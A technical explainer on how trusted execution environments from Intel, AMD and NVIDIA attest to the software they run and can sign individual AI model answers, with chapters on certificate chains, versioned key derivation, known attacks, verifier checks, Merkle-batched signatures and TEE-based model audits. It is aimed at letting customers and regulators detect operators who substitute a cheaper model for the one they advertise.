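# Trusted execution environments for signed AI inference: speed, trust in chip makers and the record of attacks

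## What is a trusted execution environment, and what does it promise?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that the machine's operating system and administrator should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside. The chip can also sign a statement of which software the region runs. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell processors with this feature, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to keep their data from the cloud company. A TEE could also sign claims about AI outputs. An operator, the party that runs the machines on which a model works, may tell a customer, an auditor or a regulator that a certain model produced a certain answer. They cannot see the machine to check this claim, but a TEE could sign it.

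The claim needs backing because the operator can save money by making a false one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes the problem. A provider advertises a model, say one with 70 billion parameters, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers. The provider may instead run an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. An auditor must determine from the output text alone which model is running. The evidence suggests that such substitution happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without saying where the requests go. Some of the endpoints it audited had fingerprints matching a different model from the one on sale, though the paper does not conclude that the sellers meant to deceive.

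Statistical tests can catch some model substitution. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer in a batch by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model, then counts the answers that remain surprising after an adjustment for legitimate differences in settings. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a cheaper model, the method flagged the batch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It never did so in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models. Because the method tests the batch as a whole, a regulator can't use it to determine whether a substitute wrote a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, lists lying about the identity of the deployed model among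 the threats that a regulator has to plan for.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A TEE's statements depend on three ordinary cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which AMD uses, produces 48 bytes whether the input is a one-line prompt or the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so the 48 bytes can stand in for the file.

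A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible.

A valid signature does not show whose key made it, so the verifier (the party doing the checking) also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party or device. Certificates form chains. A chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs one for the key of a single chip, and the chip's key signs the statement being checked. The verifier needs only the maker's root public key to check every link. If the root private key leaks, no chain that starts from it can be trusted.

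### How the hardware seals off a program

In an ordinary cloud, a program called the hypervisor lets several customers' virtual machines share one computer, and it can read and write all of their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how AMD's current design restricts that access. The processor must isolate the protected virtual machine by blocking the hypervisor's access to it. Data also leaves the processor for the memory modules, so AMD's memory controller encrypts it on the way out, with a separate key for each virtual machine. A small second processor on the same piece of silicon generates those keys and never reveals them to the hypervisor.

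Encryption alone is not enough, because the hypervisor still controls which physical page of memory each of the protected machine's addresses maps to. Without decrypting anything, it could swap two encrypted pages or replace a page with an older copy. AMD addresses this with a table that records which page belongs to which machine at which address, and the hardware checks this table when the machine accesses memory. Engineers call one part of this protection freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest value written.

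So far the distant customer has learned nothing, since isolation does not tell anyone outside which program is running. Remote attestation does. While loading the software, the chip computes a measurement, a hash of that software and its settings. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The program inside the TEE hands the chip the nonce, together with the public key of its own encrypted connection.
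3. The chip puts both into a document with the measurement and signs the document with its attestation key. Intel calls the result a quote; AMD and NVIDIA call it a report.
4. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the chip maker, checks the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old quote. The connection key ties the quote to the channel in use, so that the verifier does not check one machine while communicating with another. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains this in its design for sealing the routers that pass requests to language models. Everything depends on the root of trust, a secret and some code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, from which a hierarchy of keys is derived.

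A quote identifies the software but does not show that it is trustworthy. If the operator loads a program with a backdoor, the chip will measure that program accurately and sign the result. The verifier must therefore already know which measurements belong to trustworthy software, and someone must have read that software. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* includes the verifier's checking code in the TCB. This is sensible, because a verifier that does not compare the measurement with the trusted ones will accept a genuine quote for any program.

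### Secrecy and integrity

TEEs are meant to stop outsiders from reading the data (secrecy) or altering the computation (integrity). A hospital that sends patient records to a rented machine cares mostly about secrecy, while someone who wants to know which model wrote an answer cares mostly about integrity.

The word "integrity" has two meanings in this literature. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses it for the measurement, which is the record of what the TEE loaded. Asad and colleagues use it for the hardware's detection of later tampering with memory. A trustworthy answer requires both, because the measurement shows which software started, and tamper detection gives reason to believe that the same software was still running, undisturbed, when the answer was produced.

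A signed inference statement is a signature, made inside a TEE, over the hashes of a model, an input and an output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has a version that it calls a proof of inference:

$$\sigma_{\inf} = \mathrm{Sign}_{att}(\text{'InfAtt'},\ h(\pi, \sigma_{in}, \sigma_{M}, y))$$

Here *h* is the hash function, π is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and *y* is the output. The terms σ<sub>in</sub> and σ<sub>M</sub> are earlier signatures over the inputs and the model. Because the last signature covers the earlier ones, the signatures no longer match if someone swaps the model or edits an input afterwards.

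The signing key has to stay secret even when the weights, prompt and answer in this formula are all public. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign any combination of model, prompt and answer on a laptop, without running the model. With the type of signature that AMD uses for its reports, the private key is 48 bytes long, so one short string has to be kept secret instead of gigabytes of data. A flaw that only lets an attacker read memory is still enough to forge signatures if the key is in the part of memory that the attacker can read.

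Attacks can therefore be sorted by what the attacker gains. Some let the attacker read the workload. Older AMD chips, for example, always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor that watches the encrypted memory can infer patterns in the data. Newer AMD chips can close this side channel (an unintended signal from which an attacker can infer a secret) by hiding the ciphertext too. Other attacks let the attacker alter the workload, as the page-swapping hypervisor would. In a third group, the attacker forges attestation by obtaining a key that can sign quotes for software that never ran. Asad and colleagues cite a case in which researchers chained firmware flaws on the first generation of chips with AMD's current design, extracted the secret from which the attestation keys derive, and could then forge reports.

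The three groups correspond to the three guarantees in the AMD primer: confidentiality, integrity and attestation. The groups differ greatly in how serious they are for a signed answer. Forgery is the worst, because the forger needs no TEE and the false statement passes every mathematical check. Alteration corrupts answers from the attacked machine. Reading is harmful when the prompt is private or when the attacker obtains a key, and obtaining a key turns the attack into a forgery.

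### Who counts as the attacker

The standard threat model assumes that the host machine's operating system and hypervisor are hostile. According to Asad and colleagues, an attacker who controls them can read and write any of the host's memory, choose which physical pages the protected machine gets, inject interrupts, control the devices presented to it, and pause or copy it at will. In a conventional cloud, this would be a total compromise, but a TEE is supposed to keep its secrets even then.

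Nobody promises availability, because the hypervisor can always switch the machine off. AMD's threat model also excludes leaks through timing and shared caches, although there are defences against particular attacks of this kind. The customer also has to trust AMD's silicon and firmware, its handling of the root keys and the service that distributes its certificates.

The chip makers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. In the cloud, one company usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, so a customer who uses an enclave to avoid trusting that company's software must still trust its technicians not to probe the memory modules.

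Schneier describes the value of a TEE as a separation of powers, in which one party runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data. But in signed inference, an operator that uses a TEE to vouch for its own model runs the chip and typically chooses the software too, so the chip maker is the only independent party.

### From SGX to Blackwell

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) was the first of the products covered here. CanaryBit's *Intel SGX vs TDX* (2022), a vendor's comparison, dates its introduction to a 2013 workshop article. SGX protects an enclave, a walled-off part of one program, while the rest of the program and the whole operating system stay outside. (People also use "enclave" loosely for any TEE.) This keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers must split their programs in two and adapt the protected part to a restricted environment.

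AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which reached the market in 2017, instead protects a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into it with few changes. Such a TEE is usually called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The first version encrypted memory but left the processor's registers, which hold the values in immediate use, open to the hypervisor whenever the guest paused. SEV-ES encrypted the registers. SEV-SNP, which arrived in 2021 with the server chips code-named Milan, added the table that stops the hypervisor from rearranging pages. Only SEV-SNP matters much for signing answers, because the earlier versions did little to protect integrity.

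Intel followed AMD with its own confidential virtual machine, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which launched in January 2023 with the fourth generation of Xeon server processors (SecurityWeek, *Intel Adds TDX to Confidential Computing Portfolio*). According to slides that Intel showed at the FOSDEM conference in February 2024, four cloud providers offered TDX on selected machines of that generation, and it became generally available only with the fifth.

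Large language models do most of their work on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE that covers only the CPU leaves the model unprotected on the GPU. NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU announced in 2022, was the company's first with its own TEE, and the Blackwell generation came next. In a post on its community site, Intel describes how TDX protects data on the CPU, the GPU's TEE protects it on the GPU, and an extension called TDX Connect protects it as it moves between them. Intel's Xeon 6 processors support the extension and NVIDIA planned to support the matching standard on Blackwell, but Intel did not expect operating systems and devices to be ready until later in 2025.

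### Intel ends SGX

On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that it would deprecate SGX on the Xeon processors that had it, after telling customers for some time on a support page that it had no plans to do so. The server generation code-named Diamond Rapids will be the last with SGX, and Intel will concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Diamond Rapids is not due to launch until 2027, as Roach (2026) reported in November in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*. Intel has promised security updates for existing platforms into the early 2030s.

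The fullest account of the reasons is Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era", 2026), in Russian. Splitting a program in two is worth the trouble for a small critical component but becomes a burden across thousands of virtual servers. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba offer TDX in their clouds. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as a tacit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for cloud hosts. Intel's plans for TDX include stronger attestation, quantum-resistant cryptography, and work with NVIDIA to align CPU and GPU protections for large language models.

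The change makes software harder to verify. An SGX quote can attest to a small piece of code that an auditor might read in full, while a TDX quote covers a virtual machine with an entire operating system. Antipov warns that organisations which use SGX to check particular components will have to rethink their designs. Intel's 2024 slides also say that TDX's remote attestation uses SGX's, so the Xeons that come after Diamond Rapids will need some other way to sign their quotes.

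## How does a chip prove which software it is running?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA must all stop the operator from falsifying the measurement, even though the operator's own hypervisor loads the software. Each maker therefore gives the hashing and signing to components that the hypervisor cannot control, and certifies the signing key so that outsiders can trace it to the manufacturer. The designs differ mainly in where the signing key is kept, and so in what an attacker would have to break to steal it.

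### Intel: two SGX enclaves sign for TDX

On an Intel server, the hypervisor builds a confidential virtual machine (CVM) by calling the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure using Intel's public documentation and source code. Whenever the hypervisor adds a page of memory, the module adds the page's address to a running SHA-384 hash, then adds the address and contents of each 256-byte block in the page. When the hypervisor declares the machine complete, the module freezes the final hash in a register called MRTD. If the hypervisor alters a page or skips the hashing of one, the final hash will be different.

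MRTD normally covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the machine. Four more registers, RTMR 0 to 3, record what happens next. They start at zero, and software inside the machine can change them in only one way:

$$\mathrm{RTMR}_{new} = \mathrm{SHA384}(\mathrm{RTMR}_{old} \,\|\, \text{value})$$

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. The firmware adds its configuration data to register 0. It adds the operating system's kernel, the boot parameters and the initial file system to register 1. Malicious software that starts later can add further values, but it cannot return a register to an earlier value, so it cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. However, the registers are reliable only if the firmware that fills them is. Firmware with a backdoor could record the hash of a genuine kernel and start a different one, so the verifier has to check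 MRTD as well.

To prove these values to someone else, software inside the CVM requests a report from the TDX module and supplies 64 bytes of its choice, which usually include the verifier's nonce. The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, which works like a signature except that the same secret key creates and checks it. The key never leaves the processor, so only that processor can check the code.

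Intel therefore wrote the Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave that runs on the host machine and turns the local report into a quote. It has the processor check the authentication code and then signs the report with its attestation key.

The Quoting Enclave generated the attestation key on the operator's machine, so the verifier has no reason yet to trust it. Another Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, checks that the Quoting Enclave is genuine and on the same platform, then signs the public half of the attestation key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel restricts use of the PCK to enclaves that it has signed. The PCK is specific to the processor or platform, the security version of the hardware and the version of the Provisioning Certification Enclave.

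Intel certifies the PCK in turn. When the operator registers a server, a tool extracts a manifest that carries signatures made with keys derived from the processor's hardware keys. Intel's provisioning service checks those signatures and the state of the platform's components before it issues a certificate. According to Intel, this certificate represents the highest security level that the platform's patches justify. An intermediate authority (the Platform CA or the Processor CA) signs the PCK certificate, and Intel's root certifies the intermediate authority. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines a revocation list for each of the three authorities. The full chain runs from the quote through the attestation key, the PCK and the intermediate authority to the root.

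Two of these links depend on SGX. In the design that Cheng and colleagues describe, an operator has to enable SGX in the BIOS before anyone can remotely attest a TDX machine, and SGX is part of TDX's trusted computing base (TCB). An attacker who reads the attestation key out of the Quoting Enclave can forge TDX quotes without finding a flaw in the TDX module. An attacker who obtains the PCK can also certify a new attestation key and use it to sign quotes for machines that never existed.

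### AMD: the secure processor signs directly

AMD's chain is shorter. The secure processor, the small separate processor that also generates the memory encryption keys, measures the CVM and signs the report itself. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as a chain of hashes with one step per page:

$$D_i = \mathrm{SHA384}(D_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(\text{page}_i) \,\|\, \text{address}_i \,\|\, \text{type}_i \,\|\, \text{permissions}_i)$$

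Each value *D*<sub>i</sub> depends on the one before it. If the hypervisor loads the same pages in a different order or at different addresses, the final value changes.

In a typical setup, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line, the initial file system and the processor's initial state. It leaves out everything the machine reads from a disk or network after booting, which for an AI service is likely to include the model's weights. Developers can extend the coverage to a disk by having the measured kernel check each block's hash as it reads the disk.

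Once the CVM is running, it can request a report through an encrypted channel to the secure processor, so the hypervisor cannot alter the request. As on Intel's chips, the CVM supplies 64 bytes of its own. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains those bytes, the measurement, the CVM's security policy, an identifier for the chip and the versions of its firmware. The secure processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret in the chip.

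AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) lists the certificates used to verify that signature. The AMD Root Key, a 4096-bit RSA key for one product line, certifies an intermediate key called the AMD SEV Key, which certifies the VCEK. The verifier, or someone acting for it, sends AMD's server the chip's identifier and the firmware versions from the report. The server then generates a VCEK certificate for that combination. This certificate is valid for seven years, and the root certificate for 25.

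A large enough quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that these certificates use. AMD lists an enhanced root of trust for its EPYC 9006 processors that includes Caliptra, an open-source security design, and support for LMS, a signature scheme meant to withstand such a computer.

### Why an old AMD key cannot pass for a new one

On the first two generations of SEV, each chip had one fixed endorsement key. An operator could install old, vulnerable firmware, use the flaw to extract the key, and forge reports that named any firmware version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the key stayed the same. AMD addressed this by making the key depend on the firmware version, as Shen and Qin (2026) describe in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

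Suppose that only one piece of firmware can change, and that its security version is a number from 0 to 255. The chip's permanent boot code starts from a root seed *R*, which it treats as the value for version 255, and hashes downwards:

$$T_{255} = R, \qquad T_{i-1} = H(T_i)$$

Version *v* therefore corresponds to *R* hashed 255 − *v* times, so newer versions are closer to the root seed. The boot code gives the firmware a seed made from *T*<sub>v</sub>, *S*<sub>v</sub> = *H*(0 ‖ *T*<sub>v</sub>), and the next value down the chain, *T*<sub>v−1</sub>, but not *T*<sub>v</sub> itself. The 0 is a fixed string of zeros that keeps the seeds for signing keys separate from the values in the chain. The boot code also blocks access to the root seed and erases the values for newer versions.

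Versions 3, 4 and 5 of the firmware would then receive the following:

| Firmware version | Values from the boot code | Seeds that it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *S*<sub>3</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> | 3 and older |
| 4 | *S*<sub>4</sub>, *T*<sub>3</sub> | 4, 3 and older |
| 5 | *S*<sub>5</sub>, *T*<sub>4</sub> | 5, 4, 3 and older |

Version 5 can compute the seed for version 4 as *H*(0 ‖ *T*<sub>4</sub>). It can also compute *T*<sub>3</sub> = *H*(*T*<sub>4</sub>) and use that to get the seed for version 3. An attacker who controls version 3 would need *T*<sub>4</sub> to compute the seed for version 4, but has only *T*<sub>2</sub>, which is *T*<sub>4</sub> hashed twice, and *S*<sub>3</sub>, which is also the output of a hash. Recovering *T*<sub>4</sub> from these would mean reversing the hash function, which nobody knows how to do.

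Real chips repeat this for several layers. On the Milan generation, the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have a version number, and the seed from one layer becomes the top of the next layer's chain. The VCEK therefore depends on all three version numbers.

According to its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), AMD lets newer firmware derive older keys so that a CVM can carry over secrets from an earlier version. This also lets an operator install new firmware while still signing with the old key, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificates. In the specification's example, a machine starts with version 1.51.1 and the hypervisor provisionally installs 1.51.21. Until the hypervisor commits to the update, the machine signs with a key no newer than the committed version allows, and the hypervisor can still go back to 1.51.1.

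How much an attacker gains from a leak depends on which value leaks:

- The finished VCEK for version 4 allows forgeries for that version on that chip, and no others, because one-way steps separate it from the chain.
- The chain value *T*<sub>4</sub>, which version 5 holds, allows forgeries for version 4 and everything older.
- The root seed allows forgeries for every version, and Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan chips using software alone.

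An attacker with the key for version 3 can keep signing valid version 3 reports indefinitely, because the chain does not disable old keys. AMD's design only ensures that these reports cannot pass as version 4 or 5, so it protects a verifier who rejects version 3 reports.

Cloud providers can also sign reports with a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which hides which chip produced a report. AMD keeps a secret seed for each provider that enrolls, derives the key material from that seed and the firmware version, and encrypts the result for delivery to a particular chip. In AMD's description, only this encryption is specific to the chip, so a provider's machines that run the same firmware version would hold the same signing key. An attacker who extracted it from one machine could sign for all of them. Asad and colleagues consider the VLEK equivalent to the VCEK for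 a verifier, apart from hiding the chip's identity, which seems too generous given this shared key.

### NVIDIA: a second chain for the GPU

Intel's and AMD's measurements don't extend beyond the CPU, so the GPU needs its own chain. NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs attest themselves. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between its components and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents and open-source drivers.

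NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU at manufacture. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that software, firmware and the host system never get access to this private key. When the GPU starts, its permanent boot code loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. The GPU then combines its burned-in secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key. Different firmware therefore leads to a different key, much as a different firmware version does on an AMD chip.

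The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key, and the Device Identity Key signs the certificate for the attestation key. The chain continues up through certificates for the device, NVIDIA's provisioning authority and the GPU model to NVIDIA's root certificate.

Data travels between the CVM and the GPU over a connection that the host can read and modify, so the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM opens an encrypted session with the GPU using a standard protocol called SPDM. The two sides agree on a master secret and, on an H100, derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines and transfer directions. The sender encrypts or signs the data before placing it in ordinary shared memory, and the receiver decrypts or checks it.

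Gu and colleagues found that this protection was incomplete. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the information about the command queue in plain text. A hostile host could change that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers judged that this might partly undermine the integrity of the computation and reported it to NVIDIA.

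A verifier checks the GPU's report against reference values from NVIDIA. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and the GPU's firmware. The verifier uses those identifiers to download the reference values from NVIDIA in signed files called reference integrity manifests. It then checks the files' signatures and compares each record with the permitted values. The GPU fails if any record does not match; otherwise, the user can switch it into its ready state.

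In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, this verifier runs inside the CVM, so a remote customer relies on it to check the GPU correctly. An operator could load a CVM whose checking code approves any GPU. The CPU's quote would expose this only if it covered the checking code and the customer knew which measurement to expect. NVIDIA also offers a remote service that checks the evidence from the GPU and the CPU together. Either way, NVIDIA notes, attestation usually happens once, at startup, and is not repeated for each request to the model.

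### What a verifier checks

A genuine signature can accompany an unacceptable report, so the verifier has several things to check after receiving one. A sensible order is:

1. The nonce. The report must contain the one that the verifier has just sent. If the verifier also needs to confirm the key of the connection, the CVM can hash the nonce and the key together to fit the 64 bytes available.
2. The signature chain. The verifier follows the signatures from the report to the maker's root key and compares that root with a copy it already holds. If it downloads the root each time, an attacker on the network can supply a fake root and a perfectly consistent chain beneath it. AMD's firmware also has a setting that lets the hypervisor turn signing off, which leaves zeros where the signature should be, and a verifier must reject such a report.
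3. Revocation. The maker may have withdrawn one of the certificates. Intel and AMD publish lists of revoked certificates, while NVIDIA's verifier asks an online service about each certificate in the chain.
4. The TCB version. The verifier sets a minimum version for the firmware and rejects anything older, since old versions may have known flaws. The position of each number in the report can depend on the processor. On AMD's Milan and Genoa chips, the version of the SEV-SNP firmware occupies bits 48 to 55 of the version field, but on the later Turin chips it occupies bits 24 to 31. A verifier that assumes the wrong layout will read the wrong number.
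5. The debug flag. On AMD chips this is a single bit in the CVM's policy. If it is set, the policy permits debugging, and AMD's firmware interface includes debugging commands to decrypt and encrypt a CVM's memory. The hardware and the measured software may both be genuine, but the machine offers no secrecy from its operator.
6. The measurement. The verifier compares the hash in the report with the value it expects for the approved software.

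The latest version of AMD's report allows stricter tests. Asad and colleagues list fields that record whether the chip hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, whether it checked at startup for memory modules that map two addresses to the same place, and which security fixes were active at launch and at the time of the report. These fields help against an operator with badly configured hardware, but not against someone who has stolen the signing key, because a forger can fill in every field with a value the verifier will accept.

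Even a report that passes every check describes the software only as it was at launch. If an attacker later exploits a bug in that software, a new report will still contain the same launch hash.

### Where the expected measurement comes from

The first five checks need only the nonce, the verifier's own rules, and keys and lists from the chip maker. For the sixth, the verifier has to get the hash of the approved software from somewhere else.

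The strongest method is for an auditor to independently calculate the measurement that the chip should report. The operator publishes the source code and build instructions, and the auditor reads the code and builds the same firmware, kernel and initial file system. For AMD chips, a tool called sev-snp-measure then calculates the measurement. Its inputs include the kernel's command line and the number of virtual processors, so an operator that runs the same software on machines of several sizes may have to publish several values.

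This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the auditor's build matches the operator's byte for byte. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. A compiler may arrange its output differently on each run, a library may have changed since the operator downloaded it, or the build process may write the current time into a file. Any of these changes the hash completely, and the auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the cause is a timestamp or a backdoor. The operator therefore has to fix the version of every tool and library and remove every other source of variation.

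A public log can expose an operator that shows an auditor one version of its software and runs another for certain customers. The operator has to enter every measurement in a log that allows additions but no deletions, and customers reject any measurement that isn't in it. The version for those customers must therefore be in the log too, so auditors can see that it exists and ask for its source code. The log does not show that any entry is safe. Websites' certificates already go into public logs of this kind.

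AMD offers verifiers a way to avoid tracking every measurement. Before launch, the CVM's owner can sign a statement of the expected measurement, called an identity block. The secure processor starts the machine only if the software matches, and it includes a hash of the owner's public key in the report. A verifier can then accept any software that the key's owner has approved. This is convenient for a company that rents a server and trusts its own engineers. It is much less useful to a regulator checking an AI company, because the company holds the key and could approve dishonest software.

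Outside auditors also cannot verify part of the TCB. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the code they reviewed. Most of the code for NVIDIA's GPUs is closed. NVIDIA both signs the firmware and supplies the reference values, so a match shows that the GPU is running an approved NVIDIA release. Outsiders cannot rebuild that release from source to find out what it does.

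If nobody independent can supply the expected hash, the verifier can still save the hash it receives and notice when the software changes, but it cannot tell whether the original software was what the operator claimed. An operator that provides both the program and its expected hash will pass the check every time, whether the program runs the advertised model or a cheaper one. An operator that wants to keep its code private could let an auditor inspect and build it in confidence, and the auditor could then publish the hash under its own name. Customers would have to trust the auditor's reading of code they cannot see.

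## How is a single model answer signed, and what does the signature leave unsaid?

A quote covers only what a machine loaded at startup, which excludes later prompts and answers and usually the model's weights too. An operator could request a new quote from the chip after every answer and put a hash of the answer in the 64 bytes that the software may fill in. But every quote needs a comparatively slow call to the hardware, so recent designs use one quote to certify a key and then sign the answers with that key.

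### Certifying a key that signs answers

When the program inside the TEE starts, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It puts a hash of the public key in the quote's 64 free bytes. A verifier who accepts the quote then knows that the matching private key belongs to a program with a known measurement. As long as that program never releases the key, nothing else can sign with it.

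The program also loads the weights and hashes them. The chip has measured the code that does the hashing, though not the weights themselves, so a verifier who trusts the code can trust the hash. The program must hash the same copy of the weights that it later runs. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again to load the model, the operator could swap the file between the two reads. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* prevents such a swap for its inputs by hashing the copy already in protected memory, and the same precaution works for weights.

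The paper reports tests of its design on a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take eight or nine minutes, so the program hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result. Signing is much faster. When the system answered questions about a private document, hardware quotes added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, and signatures from the key in memory added 0.003% to 0.005%.

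The faster signature depends on a more exposed key. AMD's attestation key stays in a separate processor and Intel's in a small enclave, but the answer-signing key is in the same virtual machine as the inference software and all its libraries. A bug in any of that software could leak the key, and whoever obtained it could sign false answers that trace back to a genuine quote. Operators can limit the damage by replacing the key often, as long as verifiers reject quotes for old keys.

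### One answer, from prompt to verification

Suppose a customer wants proof that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights, answered the question "Which planet has the most moons?" The customer already has a quote containing a fresh nonce and the hash of the TEE's public key. The program uses SHA-256, a hash function with a 32-byte output, and has stored the hash of the weights, *h*<sub>W</sub>.

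1. The customer sends the question *x*, the settings *c* (here the system prompt, a temperature of zero and a limit of 20 tokens) and a new 32-byte nonce *n*.
2. The model gives the answer *y*, "Saturn".
3. The program hashes the question, the settings and the answer separately. It joins those hashes to *h*<sub>W</sub> and the nonce, which makes 160 bytes, and signs the result with its private key *sk*:

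$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(h_W \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(c) \,\|\, H(y) \,\|\, n)$$

4. The operator sends back the answer, the signature and the public key.
5. The customer checks the quote, hashes the public key and confirms that this hash is in the quote.
6. The customer downloads the weights from their publisher and hashes them, hashes the question, settings and answer, adds the nonce, and checks the signature over the resulting 160 bytes.

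If the operator loaded a smaller model, the program signs a different *h*<sub>W</sub> and the last check fails. The check also fails if the operator changed the question on the way in or the answer on the way out. An old signed answer fails because it contains an old nonce.

The settings need to be in the signature because they can change an answer as much as the prompt does. For example, an operator could add a system prompt that tells the model to recommend a sponsor's products. The signature in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* covers the system prompt but has no separate term for temperature or other sampling settings, so a verifier would have to check that the measured code fixes them.

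With a closed model, customers cannot calculate *h*<sub>W</sub>. The company can publish the hash, and customers can then confirm that the same weights produced all of their answers. But they have only the company's description of those weights, unless someone else has tested them.

### One signature for a thousand answers

A busy service can also sign answers in batches. A Merkle tree, a standard structure made of hashes, lets one signature cover the whole batch while each customer checks only their own answer.

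To sign a batch of 1,024 answers, for example, the program hashes each answer's 160-byte statement into a 32-byte leaf. It then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 512 hashes. After ten rounds of pairing, only one hash remains, called the root, and the program signs it.

To check an answer, a customer needs the neighbouring hash at each of the ten levels, which makes a path of ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes. The customer hashes their own leaf with the first of these, hashes the result with the second, and so on through the tenth. The final result should match the signed root. Changing the answer changes the leaf and every hash above it. The path grows slowly with batch size. In a batch of 1,048,576 answers, each answer's path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

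The first hash in each path is another customer's leaf. If a leaf contained only a short answer, the customer who received the path could hash "Jupiter" and "Saturn" to see which one matched. Here the secret nonce prevents this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* suggests adding a random string, called a salt, to each leaf for the same purpose. Predictable inputs need a salt too, because anyone can test guesses against an unsalted hash. The paper's appendix therefore goes too far in stating that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them.

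The paper also measured the time saved in an application that finds what several parties' private data have in common. With hardware quotes, measurement and attestation took 9.2–10.9 milliseconds per party with two parties and 6.1–6.6 milliseconds with six. Signing with the key in memory reduced this to 0.42–0.62 milliseconds. Batching therefore matters most to an operator that wants the hardware key to cover every answer. Customers have to wait longer, though, because nobody gets a signature until the batch closes.

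### Attestable Audits: linking an answer to a safety test

A hash of secret weights becomes more useful if an independent auditor has tested the model with that hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when the company will not show the auditor its weights and the auditor will not show the company its test questions. Both send their secrets to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes only the score.

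The audit starts when the TEE boots from a public software image, generates an encryption key pair and attests to the public key. The company checks the attestation and encrypts its model so that only this TEE can open it. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that hostile code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the rest of the system. It then publishes a single overall score in a public log, with an attestation containing the hashes of the model and the test.

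A second TEE serves the model to users. It downloads the audit's attestation and includes it in its own, and it shuts down if the company loads a model with a different hash. A user encrypts a prompt to this TEE and gets back an answer with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and score. A user who gets a harmful answer could later show a regulator that the model gave it despite passing the audit.

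As an optional first step, a TEE can compress a large model by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) and attest that the small version came from the large one. The company can then audit the small version and serve the large one. The two may still behave differently, so a score for the small version is only an estimate for the large one.

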